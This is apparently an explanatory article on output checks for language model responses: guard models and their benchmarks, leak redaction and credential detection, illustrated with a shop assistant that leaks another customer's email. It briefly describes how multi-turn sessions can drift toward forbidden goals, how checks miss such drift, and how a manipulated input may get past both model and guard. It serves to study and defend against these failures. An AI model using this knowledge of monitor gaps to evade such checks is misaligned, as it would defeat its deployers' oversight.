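# Output checks on language model responses: moderation, leak redaction, format validation and policy enforcement, and what they leave uncovered

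## What an output check is and which question it answers

A language model is a program that takes a prompt and generates text piece by piece. The text it produces in one turn is called a response. Companies use these models in customer chats, search boxes and coding tools, where a person reads the response or another program acts on it. An output check is a test that software applies to a response before or while the recipient gets it. Common checks look for harmful content, information the recipient has no right to see, a structure the receiving program cannot read, and breaches of the rules set by the deployer, which is the organisation that builds a product on the model.

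### From a response to an action

In form, an output check is a function. It takes a response, together with whatever context the deployer's software passes along: often the user's last message, sometimes a customer record, sometimes nothing. It returns a verdict and an action. The verdict is a judgement on the response, and the action settles what the recipient gets. There are six possible actions:

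- ship: the response goes out as it stands
- redact: the software removes or masks part of the response and sends the rest
- replace: the recipient gets a different text, usually a message that the deployer wrote in advance
- regenerate: the model tries again
- withhold: the recipient gets nothing, or an error
- send to a person: somebody reviews the response before it goes any further

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) uses a simpler definition, in which a guard is a computable function that takes a prompt and an output and returns either block or pass. That is enough for proving theorems, but it combines the verdict and the action in a single value, and deployers usually want to keep them separate.

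A small example in Guardrails AI's *OnFail Actions*, the documentation of a library for checking model output, shows why. A model has returned "damn you!" and a test for toxic language has failed it. Under the setting "fix", the recipient gets "you!". Under "refrain", the recipient gets an empty response. Under "reask", the library sends the model a new prompt that includes the error message, and under "noop" the original text goes out while the library logs the failure. The verdict is the same every time. (The "fix" result also shows that a redacted response can pass the test and still be no use to anybody.)

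Amazon's cloud service Bedrock has a setting for the same purpose. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a detect mode, in which the service records harmful content it finds, such as violence, but takes no action. A deployer can run this mode on live traffic to find out how often the check would have interfered with customers before switching on blocking.

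Output checks less often send a response to a person for review. The guardrails in Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails* can allow, block, redact or retry, but only a tool call can wait for approval. UiPath's *Agent Guardrail Escalation App* lets an employee review an agent's finished output before it goes back to the user.

### Where the check sits

The check runs after the model responds and before the recipient sees the response. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes the usual order. The service first evaluates the user's input. If the input breaks a policy, the service returns a preset message and discards any work the model has done. Otherwise, the model responds, and the service evaluates the response and returns it unchanged, masks parts of it or replaces it. The deployer still pays for generating a response that the service replaces.

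In OpenAI's library for building agents, the check runs a function on the output and throws an error if the function reports a violation. The deployer's code catches the error and determines what the user sees instead.

*Persona Guardrail* (2026), a defence framework for agents, treats the output check as the final enforcement point and notes that it can block a bad response even when an attack has already influenced the agent. The check works regardless of how the response came about, but this independence is limited when the check is itself a language model. OpenAI's *How to use guardrails* warns that such a check has the same vulnerabilities as the model it guards, so one manipulated input may get past both.

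Four other safeguards sit close enough to output checks that people confuse them.

Training comes before any output check. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a training method that rewards the model for helpful answers and penalizes it for unsafe ones in proportion to their severity. The paper calls this method "output-centric", which is confusing because training changes how likely bad responses are in all later conversations but doesn't examine any particular response before it reaches a customer. The paper also reports that the failures remaining after training were less severe, but because some remained, there is still a reason to check outputs afterwards.

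Input checks examine the user's request. They can run before the model starts, or alongside it to save time, and they can spare the deployer the cost of answering an off-topic or hostile question. But they can't assess an answer that doesn't exist yet, and an innocent question can still get a bad answer.

Limits on an agent's actions apply to what the system does. An agent is a model that can call tools, for instance to issue a refund or delete a file. AWS sells a policy engine that intercepts an agent's requests and tests them against fixed rules before the agent may use a tool. One sample rule allows a refund agent to process refunds of less than $500, regardless of how the agent words its message to the customer. Amer and colleagues make the same distinction in their theory between a guard, which examines a text before anyone uses it, and a monitor, which watches the actions of a running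 program and can stop the next one.

The gap between text and action matters because agents often work in chains. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final output. An earlier agent in the chain may have changed a database without any output check running, so the guide tells developers to put validation next to the tool that causes the side effect.

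Session monitoring covers the whole sequence of turns, tool calls and results in one conversation or task, not just a single response. According to *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026), a filter on single turns usually returns "allow" or "deny", whereas a session layer returns running scores, mild notices to the user and, optionally, an audit log.

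Deployers can combine all of these. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a safety-trained model surrounded by input filters, output filters and content monitors. It adds that technical safeguards do not reliably prevent harmful behaviour in every context.

### What products called guardrails examine

The word "guardrail" covers nearly everything above, so a deployer who uses guardrails may not have an output check. The custom guardrails in Mistral's *Moderation & Guardrailing* apply only to input. They run before the request reaches the model, and a violation ends the request with an error. This is easy to miss because a successful response includes a field named "guardrails" that contains safety scores for the request. To check the model's responses, a deployer can send them to Mistral's separate moderation service.

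Snowflake, a data platform, has given similar names to a product that checks a model's inputs and one that checks its outputs. *Cortex AI Guardrails* scans one kind of input, the results that tools return to the model, for hidden instructions. Even in blocking mode, it gives the model a warning about the suspicious passage and leaves the final response alone. The earlier Cortex Guard was an output check, which Snowflake describes as evaluating responses before they return to the application.

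Other vendors offer output checks together with other controls. Microsoft lets deployers place controls at the user's input, the tool call, the tool's reply and the final output, though the two tool positions are still in preview. In its system, an agent's guardrail overrides the underlying model's, so a strict setting on the model gives no protection if the agent's setting is lax. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists five positions, one of which steers the conversation across turns. Slack uses "guardrails" to cover safety instructions in the prompt, filtering of web links, validation of the output format and content filters.

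A buyer should ask what text the product examines and at what moment. The name won't settle it.

### Two questions

An output check determines whether a response is acceptable to ship, meaning fit to deliver to this recipient now under the rules in force. A separate question is whether the session is on course, meaning still heading towards a permitted goal by permitted steps.

The answers can come apart in both directions, which gives four combinations.

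- Acceptable response, session on course. A customer asks when his parcel will arrive and the assistant gives him the delivery date of his own order.
- Unacceptable response, session on course. The customer asks the same question, and the answer includes a neighbour's phone number from the wrong record. Someone has to fix the response, but there is nothing wrong with what the customer wants or with how the assistant set about helping him.
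- Acceptable response, session off course. Over many turns a user asks for harmless facts about one person. No single answer gives much away, but together they are enough to find and target that person. Mishra and colleagues call this aggregation leakage.
- Unacceptable response, session off course. A conversation opens with a routine question about a policy, drifts through a series of troubleshooting steps towards a forbidden goal, and ends in a response that spells out the forbidden instructions.

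Mishra and colleagues formally define sessions in which every turn scores as low-risk but the session as a whole breaks the policy. The ordinary cases are enough to tell the questions apart.

The remedies differ as well. Changing or withholding one response is enough to keep the neighbour's phone number from being disclosed. It does little to stop the user who is assembling a profile, because he already has the earlier answers and can ask again. For a problematic session, Mishra and colleagues suggest a warning, added friction, an audit log entry, or a stricter policy.

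Passing the entire conversation to an output check does not merge the questions. The added context helps with some responses, but the check can take in twenty turns and still return a verdict on only the last one. Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, is a separate model that labels text as safe or unsafe. It classifies prompts and responses within a conversation of several turns, but each label still applies to a prompt or a response, not to the conversation as a whole. More context can also make checking harder, and OpenAI reports that some customers deliberately show their guardrails only the latest message because a long conversation can confuse the checking model.

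### How to count errors

An output check flags responses it classifies as unacceptable. A false positive occurs when it flags an acceptable response, and a false negative when it passes an unacceptable one. According to OpenAI's guide, false positives annoy customers and make the assistant seem less helpful, while false negatives can do the business lasting harm. The guide recommends that deployers build a set of test cases and sort the results into a confusion matrix, a table that counts right and wrong verdicts of each kind.

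Five measures can be calculated from such a table. Suppose a check examines 10,000 responses from live traffic, of which 100 are unacceptable. It flags 90 of the unacceptable responses and 198 of the 9,900 acceptable ones. Now suppose the same check, with the same error rates, runs on a test set of 10,000 responses, half of which are unacceptable.

| Measure | Definition | Live traffic | Test set |
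|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | share of acceptable responses that the check flags | 2% | 2% |
| False negative rate | share of unacceptable responses that the check passes | 10% | 10% |
| Recall | share of unacceptable responses that the check flags | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | share of flags that are right | 31% | 98% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.46 | 0.94 |

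F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are. Bad responses are rarer in the last column than in the one before it, so most of the check's flags there land on good responses, even though the check itself is no worse. A deployer can therefore learn little from an F1 score on a balanced test set about how many flags in production will be mistakes without also knowing how common bad responses are there.

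No single rate is enough either, because a check can reach a false negative rate of zero by flagging everything, or a false positive rate of zero by passing everything. Amer and colleagues call a guard sound if it blocks every forbidden output, permissive if it passes every permitted one, and exact if it does both. These definitions apply to every output the model could produce, whereas a measured rate describes a sample.

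All of the measures also depend on someone having labelled the responses correctly. OpenAI's guide demonstrates a check on an assistant that must not recommend breeds of cat or dog. The check scores each response from 1 to 5 and blocks anything at 3 or above. One of the guide's test requests, for general advice to a new dog owner, is meant to pass, but the check gives the response a 3 and blocks it. This looks like a false positive, but the guide doesn't print the blocked response, which may have named a breed, so the request alone doesn't show whether the check was wrong.

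### The shop assistant

An online shop's assistant that answers customers and handles refunds illustrates all four kinds of check. The assistant must return its response as JSON, a text format made of named fields, so that the shop's software can process it. A schema, which is a machine-readable description of the structure, requires three fields: `reply` (the message for the customer), `refund_eur` (the refund amount in euros) and `order_id` (the order concerned). The shop also has a rule that the assistant may refund at most 50 euros without human involvement.

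A customer named Ben is chatting with the assistant, which sends him this response:

```json
{"reply": "Sorry about that. I have refunded 40 euros and sent a copy to anna.k@example.com.", "refund_eur": 40, "order_id": "A-1093"}
```

Order A-1093 belongs to another customer, and so does the email address. This is the fourth refund of 40 euros in the conversation.

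## How moderation judges whether a response is harmful

Moderation checks for harmful content. A list of forbidden words does this badly because harmful and harmless text share so much vocabulary. OpenAI's developer guide *How to use the moderation API* includes a test request from someone who "would kill for" a cup of coffee, and OpenAI's moderation service lets it through. Current systems mostly use guard models, which can take the surrounding text into account.

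### What a guard model takes in and gives out

A guard model usually gets the response, the prompt that led to it, and a taxonomy, which is a list of the kinds of harm to look for. It labels the response safe or unsafe and often returns a category of harm.

Qwen3Guard, a family of open guard models from the Chinese company Alibaba, is a typical case. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the version that judges finished responses receives instructions, the taxonomy, the conversation and the required answer format. Its answer has three parts: how severe the harm is, which category it belongs to, and whether the response refuses the user's request. The taxonomy has eight categories for responses:

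- violence, including instructions for it and depictions of it
- non-violent crime, such as hacking or theft
- sexual content
- personal information shared without authorization
- suicide and self-harm
- unethical acts, a broad category that includes discrimination, threats and insults
- politically sensitive topics, meaning demonstrably false claims about governments, historical events or public figures
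- copyright violation

A ninth category, for attempts to override the model's instructions, applies only to prompts. If such an attempt succeeds, the guard classifies the response by whatever harm it contains.

Other developers use different lists. OpenAI's service has 13 categories, including three for self-harm. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes an open guard of the same name that follows 46 written policies with 2,940 subcategories. Seventeen of the policies cover harmless material. The guard returns only a probability that the response is unsafe, without a category.

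The lists also differ on what counts as harm. Qwen3Guard's taxonomy includes insults and offensive language, while HaloGuard 2.0 treats a rude response as safe if it gives no practical help with anything harmful. A response that calls a customer an idiot could therefore fail one check and pass the other, even if both guards work as designed. Some guards use a policy written by the deployer instead of a fixed list.

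Some systems, such as the code in OpenAI's guide, send only the response to the moderation service, without the prompt. This is simpler, but some responses are unclear without the prompt. Lenin and colleagues give the example of a response that begins "Sure, here is the recipe", which may be about soup or explosives.

### Three ways to reach a verdict

In the most common design, the guard writes its verdict as text. The deployer's software combines the instructions, the prompt and the response into one text, and the guard continues it with a word such as "unsafe" and the name of a category. The Qwen Team trained Qwen3Guard to do this on more than 1.19 million labelled examples. Some were pairs with similar wording, such as a question about making a bomb and one about making a cake, so that the guard wouldn't learn to treat the word "make" as a sign of danger. Several Qwen models voted on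 the labels for unlabelled data, and their votes reached an F1 above 0.9 on a set that people had labelled.

A guard of this kind judges a finished response. If a deployer wants to check a response while the user is reading it, the guard has to process all the text so far again each time another piece arrives.

A classification head avoids the rereading. As a language model processes a text, it computes a list of numbers at every token that represents everything up to that point. A classification head is a small set of extra weights that turns those numbers directly into scores. HaloGuard 2.0 has a list of 1,024 numbers, h, at each token, and its head calculates

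p(unsafe) = softmax(W·h + b), taking the "unsafe" entry

where W is a table of 2 × 1,024 weights, b is a pair of constants, and softmax converts the two resulting scores into probabilities that add up to one. One pass through the response gives a probability at every token. How a deployer turns that series of probabilities into a decision to stop is a separate problem.

A head needs more detailed training labels, because the guard has to be trained to find the onset, the point where the first unsafe passage of a response starts. Most datasets only label whole responses. The Qwen Team estimated onsets by having models continue each unsafe response from every token. The team chose the first token where at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or borderline and a large model agreed that the text so far was already unsafe. Lenin and colleagues labelled every token before the onset safe and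 every token from it onwards unsafe, and gave extra weight to tokens within 16 positions of the onset.

The head has to classify the response before the response is complete, which makes it somewhat less accurate. The streaming versions of Qwen3Guard score about two F1 points lower on average than the versions that write a verdict on the full text.

The third design asks which label better explains the text. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, built a guard called LLaDA-Guard on a masked diffusion model, a kind of language model that fills in gaps anywhere in a text instead of always continuing from the end. It judges a response as follows:

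1. The software places the label "unsafe" alongside the prompt and the response, and hides about 15% of the response's tokens.
2. The model predicts the hidden tokens, and the software records how much probability it gave to the real ones.
3. The software repeats this with other hidden tokens, three selections in all, and averages the results.
4. It does the same with the label "safe".
5. It subtracts the second result from the first.

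In symbols, the score estimates

log p(response | prompt, unsafe) − log p(response | prompt, safe)

and a positive score means unsafe. If safe and unsafe responses are equally common to begin with, a standard formula converts the score into a probability.

The argument for this design is that a guard trained to predict the response's own tokens can't rely on a suspicious phrase and ignore everything else as easily as one trained to predict only a one-word verdict. As evidence, Lek and colleagues made the finished LLaDA-Guard predict the verdict directly. Its F1 on BeaverTails, a set of questions and answers with safety labels, was 73.4, compared with 82.2 using reconstruction. But the comparison is biased towards reconstruction, because they had trained the weights for that and not for giving verdicts.

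The gain over other guards is less clear. LLaDA-Guard has the best average F1 over six benchmarks, at 84.9 against 84.8 for WildGuard, an older open guard. But three of the six contain only prompts, and on the three that contain responses, WildGuard averages 90.4 and LLaDA-Guard 89.3. The better case for LLaDA-Guard is its calibration, or how closely its stated probabilities match how often it is right. The average gap is 8.8 percentage points for LLaDA-Guard, 10.9 for WildGuard and 13.8 for the largest Qwen3Guard. Calibration matters to a deployer who wants to treat a 60% verdict differently from a 99% one. However, LLaDA-Guard needs six scoring passes for each verdict, where a direct verdict needs one, and Lek and colleagues tested it only in English.

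### A label between safe and unsafe

Qwen3Guard's severity label has a value between safe and unsafe, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on whose rules apply. The Qwen Team added it because judgments of borderline cases differ across datasets and deployers, so a guard with only two labels will contradict some of those judgments whichever label it picks. A deployer can count controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode).

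The choice can matter more than the choice of guard. On Aegis, a set of prompts with strict labels, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard has an F1 of 90.8 in strict mode and 76.3 in loose mode. On a more permissive set from OpenAI the order reverses, with 68.3 in strict mode and 80.7 in loose. (Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size.)

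The effect is smaller for responses. For the same model, the modes differ by at most about five points on any English response set. The Qwen Team suspects that this is because dataset makers disagree more about the risk of prompts than of responses. Some let a borderline prompt through on the assumption that the model will answer it safely, while others would rather block it.

The data contained few controversial examples, so the team split it in half and trained a strict and a lenient model on each half by varying the proportions of safe and unsafe examples. Each pair of models then classified the other half, and the team labelled an example controversial if the two disagreed. The label therefore originally marked disagreement between models from the same family, and these may not be the examples that people would disagree about.

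### Why the prompt can't settle the label

Labeling a response by the request that led to it causes errors in both directions. If somebody asks how to commit arson and the assistant declines, or explains how investigators establish the cause of a fire, the response is safe even though the request is harmful. The opposite happens when somebody innocently asks how toxic a pesticide is and the answer, after several paragraphs, starts explaining how to synthesize it. Both examples come from Lenin and colleagues.

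OpenAI's guide has a working example of the second kind. A request to describe a scene from a violent film passes the input check, the response fails the output check, and the user gets an apology. The guide doesn't include the response, so it's hard to tell whether the model wrote anything objectionable. OpenAI suggests that a creative writing platform might set its threshold higher for some topics.

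A response may open with a refusal and then explain the forbidden procedure. Lenin and colleagues count such a response as unsafe from the point where the procedure begins.

Their training data gives an idea of how often the shortcut of copying each prompt's label to its response would fail. In the first phase, 264,059 responses answered prompts from the pool for harmful topics, but the entire corpus contained only 144,721 unsafe responses. Copying the labels would have wrongly marked at least 45% of the responses in that pool as unsafe.

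A guard can learn the shortcut even from correct labels. Lek and colleagues tested for this with 250 safe responses, pairing each with a safe prompt and then an unsafe one. Each response was safe in both pairings, so the verdict should not have changed. With the unsafe prompts, the share of responses judged unsafe rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard, 13 for Llama Guard 4 and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. The verdicts of ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use a separate template for judging responses, barely changed. However, ShieldGemma is among the weakest guards on the usual response benchmarks, so passing this test alone doesn't make a guard good.

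### The matched-pair test

Lenin and colleagues tested their own guard for the same fault with 332 matched pairs, each made up of one prompt and two responses. One response starts harmlessly and turns harmful partway through, while the other stays safe throughout. The guard should flag the first and pass the second. The base guard, taken after the first phase of training, did both in about one pair in seven.

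| What the base guard flagged | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| only the unsafe response (correct) | 13.9% |
| both responses | 45.8% |
| neither response | 40.4% |
| only the safe response | 0% |

The guard gave both responses the same verdict in 86% of the pairs, and the responses in each pair share a prompt. The pairs in which it flagged neither are ambiguous, since a guard that read both responses closely might still miss a subtle harm. It is harder to explain why such a guard would flag both. The timing is stronger evidence that the guard was reacting to the prompt rather than the response. On the unsafe responses, its first flag came a median of 40 tokens before the harmful content began.

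Lenin and colleagues also point to the zero in the last row, arguing that a guard that read the responses would sometimes get a pair backwards. This is weaker evidence, because a guard that ignored the responses completely would never tell twins apart, correctly or not. This one did so in 13.9% of pairs and was right each time, so the responses must have had some effect on its judgments, though not nearly enough.

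This came from the training data. Models that answer harmful requests tend to start immediately, so only 2.2% of the unsafe responses in the first phase had any safe text before the harmful content. The guard could therefore do well in training by choosing a label based on the prompt and keeping it throughout the response.

The remedy was a second training set of 106,043 responses, in which every safe response is paired with an unsafe response to the same prompt. The paired responses use similar words and are similar in length, so the prompt and topic no longer predict the label. About half of the unsafe responses begin with a safe passage.

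Two earlier attempts had failed. In the first, the developers relabelled 19,033 borderline responses as safe without adding unsafe counterparts. This halved the false positive rate but lowered recall by 17 points, apparently because the guard had learned to treat whole topics as safe. In the second, the safe and unsafe twins came from different models. The share of correct pairs rose from 13.9% to 88%, but the average F1 on public benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. The developers believe the guard had partly learned to recognize each model's writing style. They then generated both twins with the same model.

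They then trained a copy of the base guard on the new set and averaged its weights with the original's. The average F1 on six benchmarks rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and false positives fell from 1,465 to 912.

Averaging also brought back some of the old fault. In an earlier round, the corrected copy alone had a recall of 72.6% on harm that began partway through a response, compared with 47.6% for the averaged guard, although the averaged guard did better on the benchmarks. Lenin and colleagues give no matched-pair score for the guard they released, so it is unclear how much of the shortcut remains in it. The matched pairs also came from the same process as the corrective data, which would favour any guard trained on that data.

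### How accurate current guards are

Lenin and colleagues compare guards on six English sets of labelled responses. The table shows F1 scores, multiplied by 100, for some of the guards, along with their sizes in billions of parameters.

| Guard | Size | HarmBench | SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | XSTest-Response | Aegis 2.0 | WildGuardTest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaloGuard 2.0 | 0.8 | 96.4 | 81.7 | 83.0 | 85.4 | 83.5 | 71.9 | 83.6 |
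| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 8 | 87.2 | 70.5 | 86.6 | 92.1 | 86.1 | 78.9 | 83.6 |
| Shieldstral | 3 | 87.0 | 62.0 | 85.0 | 93.5 | 87.2 | 80.4 | 82.5 |
| WildGuard | 7 | 86.3 | 64.2 | 84.4 | 94.7 | 83.2 | 75.4 | 81.4 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 20 | 88.2 | 63.8 | 83.8 | 93.8 | 75.2 | 80.7 | 80.9 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 | 83.3 | 42.5 | 68.6 | 88.9 | 63.7 | 66.4 | 68.9 |

A guard model's size is a poor guide to its score. HaloGuard 2.0, the smallest in the table, ties for first place, while Llama Guard 4 comes last with 15 times as many parameters. But HaloGuard 2.0's high average depends on its results on HarmBench and SafeRLHF. On the other four sets, it scores an average of five points below the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard.

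These figures come from HaloGuard 2.0's developer and probably overstate the guard's performance. Lenin and colleagues chose its decision thresholds on the same six benchmarks they used to score it. When they chose thresholds on half of each benchmark and scored the guard on the other half, the result fell only slightly, from 83.6 to 83.3, but this test covers only the effect of the thresholds. They also based the corrective training data on errors the guard had made on these benchmarks. They screened out copies and near-duplicates of the test items, but training on new examples of the same kinds of mistake could still help more on these benchmarks than on a deployer's traffic. The scores for the other guards come from two other developers' reports.

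HaloGuard 2.0 performs worst on WildGuardTest, which includes many adversarial conversations. It misses 30.1% of the harmful responses in that set, about 85, and wrongly flags 4.9% of the safe ones. Corrective training didn't reduce the miss rate, which was 28.7% beforehand, but it improved F1 by cutting false alarms from 14.1% to 4.9%. Across all six sets, the guard misses 19.5% of unsafe responses and flags 14.3% of safe ones. These benchmarks are full of sensitive topics, so an ordinary shop would probably see fewer false alarms.

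Performance also varies by language. A multilingual version of HaloGuard 2.0 averages 83.1 over 17 languages on PolyGuardPrompts, against 78.1 for the best Qwen3Guard. HaloGuard scores 87.1 in English and 88.4 in Spanish, but 73.9 in Thai and 64.2 in Hindi. It misses 22.2% of harmful responses in Hindi, compared with 4.6% in English. The benchmark uses the same 1,709 conversations in every language, so differences in content don't explain the gap. A deployer who serves several languages should ask for the figures for each one, since the average doesn't show these differences.

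### What the benchmark errors consist of

Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 errors that an intermediate version of their guard had made and compared each one with their written policies. They attributed 66.6% to the guard. In 19.4% of cases they found that the benchmark's label was wrong, and in 18.1% that the benchmark followed a different policy. (Some errors had two causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.)

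The reviewers were judging their own guard by their own rules, so another team might have attributed more of the errors to the guard. But if close to a third of the errors are not the guard's fault, a guard that applied its policy perfectly would still score well below 100, and a guard could raise its score by learning a benchmark's mistakes. It also makes little sense to rank guards on a difference of a point or two, and HaloGuard 2.0 leads Qwen3Guard by only 0.06.

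The choice of test items can affect scores even more than the labels do, so scores from different reports are hard to compare even when the benchmark has the same name. Llama Guard 3 has an F1 of 45.2 on SafeRLHF in the Qwen Team's report and 88.6 in the report by Lek and colleagues. Lek and colleagues used a sample of 1,000 responses and kept only prompts that had both a safe and an unsafe response.

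### Medicine, finance and law

General guards also have difficulty with specialized fields, where an untrained reader may not recognize the harm. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, and hiding one can mislead investors.

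Researchers built a guard for finance, medicine and law by collecting 2,646 technical terms, generating harmful and harmless prompts from them, and adding responses that complied or refused. Three large models from different companies assigned each example to one of 13 harm categories or marked it harmless. An example stayed in the data only if at least two models assigned it to the same category. One of the categories is unqualified professional advice, which isn't on OpenAI's list.

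On Choi and colleagues' own test set, ExpGuard has an F1 of 92.7 for responses and WildGuard 77.4. They emphasize this 15-point lead, but a version of Aegis-Guard came closer, at 87.2. Of the three fields, ExpGuard scores lowest in medicine, at 86.2. OpenAI's moderation service and Microsoft's Azure service scored 0.6 and 2.6, so they caught almost nothing. A deployer in one of these fields shouldn't assume that a general moderation service will catch bad professional advice.

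It is less certain that ExpGuard's lead comes from its specialized training data. When Choi and colleagues removed that data, F1 on prompts dropped from 93.3 to 85.3, but F1 on responses dropped only from 92.7 to 92.0. One possible reason is that they generated compliant responses with one model and refusals with another, so a guard might tell many of them apart by style. HaloGuard's developers suspected the same problem in their own early data. Domain experts checked only the finance labels, and they agreed almost perfectly with the three models. That is encouraging for the medical and legal labels, but it doesn't replace having a doctor or lawyer check them.

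### The shop assistant's response

A moderation guard is right to pass the shop assistant's response to Ben, because it contains no violence, insults or help with a crime. Qwen3Guard's taxonomy does include personal information shared without authorization, but confirmation messages often contain the customer's own email address, and nothing in this response shows that the address belongs to someone else. A check would need the shop's customer records to determine whose address it is.

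## How leaks are found and redacted

A leak is information reaching someone who isn't entitled to it, so whether a piece of text is a leak depends on who receives it. If Anna asks the shop assistant which email address it has for her, "anna.k@example.com" is the correct answer, but the same string is a leak in the response to Ben.

Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026) take the same view in *RedactionBench*. They rely on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that judges a disclosure by who holds the information, why, and in what setting. A phone number that is harmless in a public directory may be harmful in a medical record.

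Most detectors don't check who will receive the response. They look for a type of text, such as a password or an email address, and the deployer's software treats every match as a leak. This works for passwords, which hardly anyone should receive in a chat, but it works badly for email addresses because a shop's customers routinely see their own.

Deployers mostly look for personal data, credentials such as API keys (strings that give a program access to a private or paid service), their hidden instructions to the model, and text the model memorised from its training data.

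### Personal data

The simplest detector is a pattern that describes the shape of a string. An email address is a run of characters, an @ sign and a domain name, and little else looks like that. Sixteen digits are harder, because they could be a payment card or a parcel's tracking number. Card numbers have a built-in checksum, the Luhn test, which rules out most other numbers:

1. Starting from the right, double every second digit.
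2. If doubling gives a two-digit number, add its digits together.
3. Add up all the digits. The number passes if the total is divisible by 10.

Payment companies publish the number 4111 1111 1111 1111 for testing. The Luhn check doubles every second digit, which turns the 4 into 8 and seven of the 1s into 2s, and leaves the other eight 1s as they are. The total is 8 + 14 + 8 = 30, a multiple of 10, so the number passes. If the last digit were 2, the total would be 31 and the number would fail. One in ten arbitrary numbers passes by chance.

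Patterns can also check nearby words. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a pattern that matches a date only after "DOB" or "Date of birth", so that employment dates stay in the text.

Names have no fixed format, so finding them takes named-entity recognition, in which a trained model labels words as parts of a person's name, a place or an organisation, partly from the words around them. Yashwant and colleagues measured how much this adds, using 100 generated CVs with 900 pieces of personal data and 600 terms that had to be kept, such as skills and employers. They were redacting text before it reached a model, but the same detectors can run on a response.

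Patterns, together with a rule that removed the CV owner's name, caught 800 of the 900 pieces. The 100 they missed were all names of applicants' references, which the software didn't have in advance. Three designs with name recognition caught all 900 pieces and kept all 600 terms. The fastest of these typically took 13 milliseconds, compared with about nine seconds for the call to the language model.

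The perfect scores probably overstate how well the detectors work, because the CVs all had the same layout and used only five reference names. The recognizer also mistook the "jack" in "pallet jack" for a person until the developers added a list of words to ignore. A list like that could cause it to miss a person named Jack.

A newer design uses one model for all types of data. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that labels every token as ordinary text or as part of one of eight kinds of private data. The labels also mark where each piece of private data begins and ends, so in "Ben Morgan lives at 12 3rd St.", "Ben" begins a name and "Morgan" ends it. The software then picks the most probable valid sequence of labels, ruling out sequences in which, for example, a name ends before it begins. Deployers can adjust this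 step to redact more or less readily.

The filter's accuracy depends heavily on the test:

| Test | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| PII-Masking-300k, a synthetic benchmark, with corrected labels | 96.8% | 98.1% |
| Short texts with a clue before the data ("my home number: …") | 95.1% | 86.3% |
| Short texts with the clue after the data | 86.9% | 70.5% |
| The data alone, with no clue | 81.6% | 58.4% |
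| SPY, a set of legal and medical questions | 41.4% | 79.5% |

The correction in the first row added 2.8 points to precision. A language model reviewed items that the filter had flagged but the benchmark hadn't labelled, and classified about 10,000 of them as labels the benchmark had missed. People checked 100 of those classifications and agreed with all of them.

Clues make the most difference for dates and phone numbers. When a clue comes before them, the filter finds 89.4% of private dates and 91.9% of phone numbers, compared with 22.0% and 31.8% without a clue. In a chat, the clue is often in the user's question, and the response may contain only the date or number. A check that gets only the response will then do worse than the benchmark figure.

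The low precision on SPY has a different cause. That dataset counts only details about the person asking the question as personal data, while the filter also flags details about other people. This mismatch accounted for much of the apparent error, and after training on a tenth of SPY's training data, the filter's F1 rose from 54.5 to 96.2.

Recall also varies by language. It is at least 93.7% in each of the benchmark's six European languages, but 80.1% in Hausa on a separate synthetic test. On *REDACT* (2026), a benchmark with 25 languages and 51 types of personal data, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had an F1 of only 63.6, even with credit for partial matches. Rule-based detectors did worst on highly sensitive data and on data that the text didn't state word for word.

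### Whose data it is

People disagree about whether to redact information whose sensitivity depends on context. Brynjólfsson and colleagues had 85 people redact parts of documents. On average, they hid 89.4% of the items that the benchmark marks as always sensitive and 47.7% of those whose sensitivity depends on context. Some people hid nearly all of the context-dependent items, and others hid hardly any.

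Such items are optional in the benchmark's scoring. Systems gain points for covering the items that are always sensitive, and lose points for hiding harmless text or getting boundaries wrong. The strongest language models, working with file-editing tools, average 0.71 out of 1, and Privacy Filter scores 0.58. But the documents come without a user's question or a conversation, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a system can tell Anna from Ben.

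The shop can tell them apart because it has customer accounts. A check on the response to Ben could work like this:

1. A pattern finds "anna.k@example.com" in the message.
2. The software looks up the email addresses on the account of the customer who is logged in.
3. The address isn't there, so the software flags it.

The same lookup works for order A-1093, which isn't among Ben's orders. Yashwant and colleagues remove the details their system already has about a person. The shop needs to do the reverse, keeping the known customer's details and removing everyone else's.

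An exception is when Ben typed Anna's address himself and asked for a copy to go to her, because repeating it tells him nothing new. To recognize this, the check would need the conversation as well as the account. Some products can't provide the conversation. According to Databricks' *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints*, the model that checks an output gets only the text of the response, without earlier turns, the hidden instructions or any tool calls.

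### Credentials

Many companies give their keys a recognizable format. *SecretSifter* (2026), a tool that scans web traffic for credentials, has 134 rules for such formats. Another 52 rules cover keys with no distinctive format and match only when the vendor's name or a similar keyword appears near the value.

For keys that fit no rule, detectors often measure how varied the characters are, using Shannon entropy:

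H = −Σ p(c) · log₂ p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of the string's characters that are c, and the sum runs over the string's distinct characters. SecretSifter's default threshold is 3.5.

| String | Entropy | Above 3.5? |
|---|---|---|
| password | 2.75 | no |
| k7Qz9xP2mR4vT8wB | 4.00 | yes |
| abcdefghijklmnop | 4.00 | yes |

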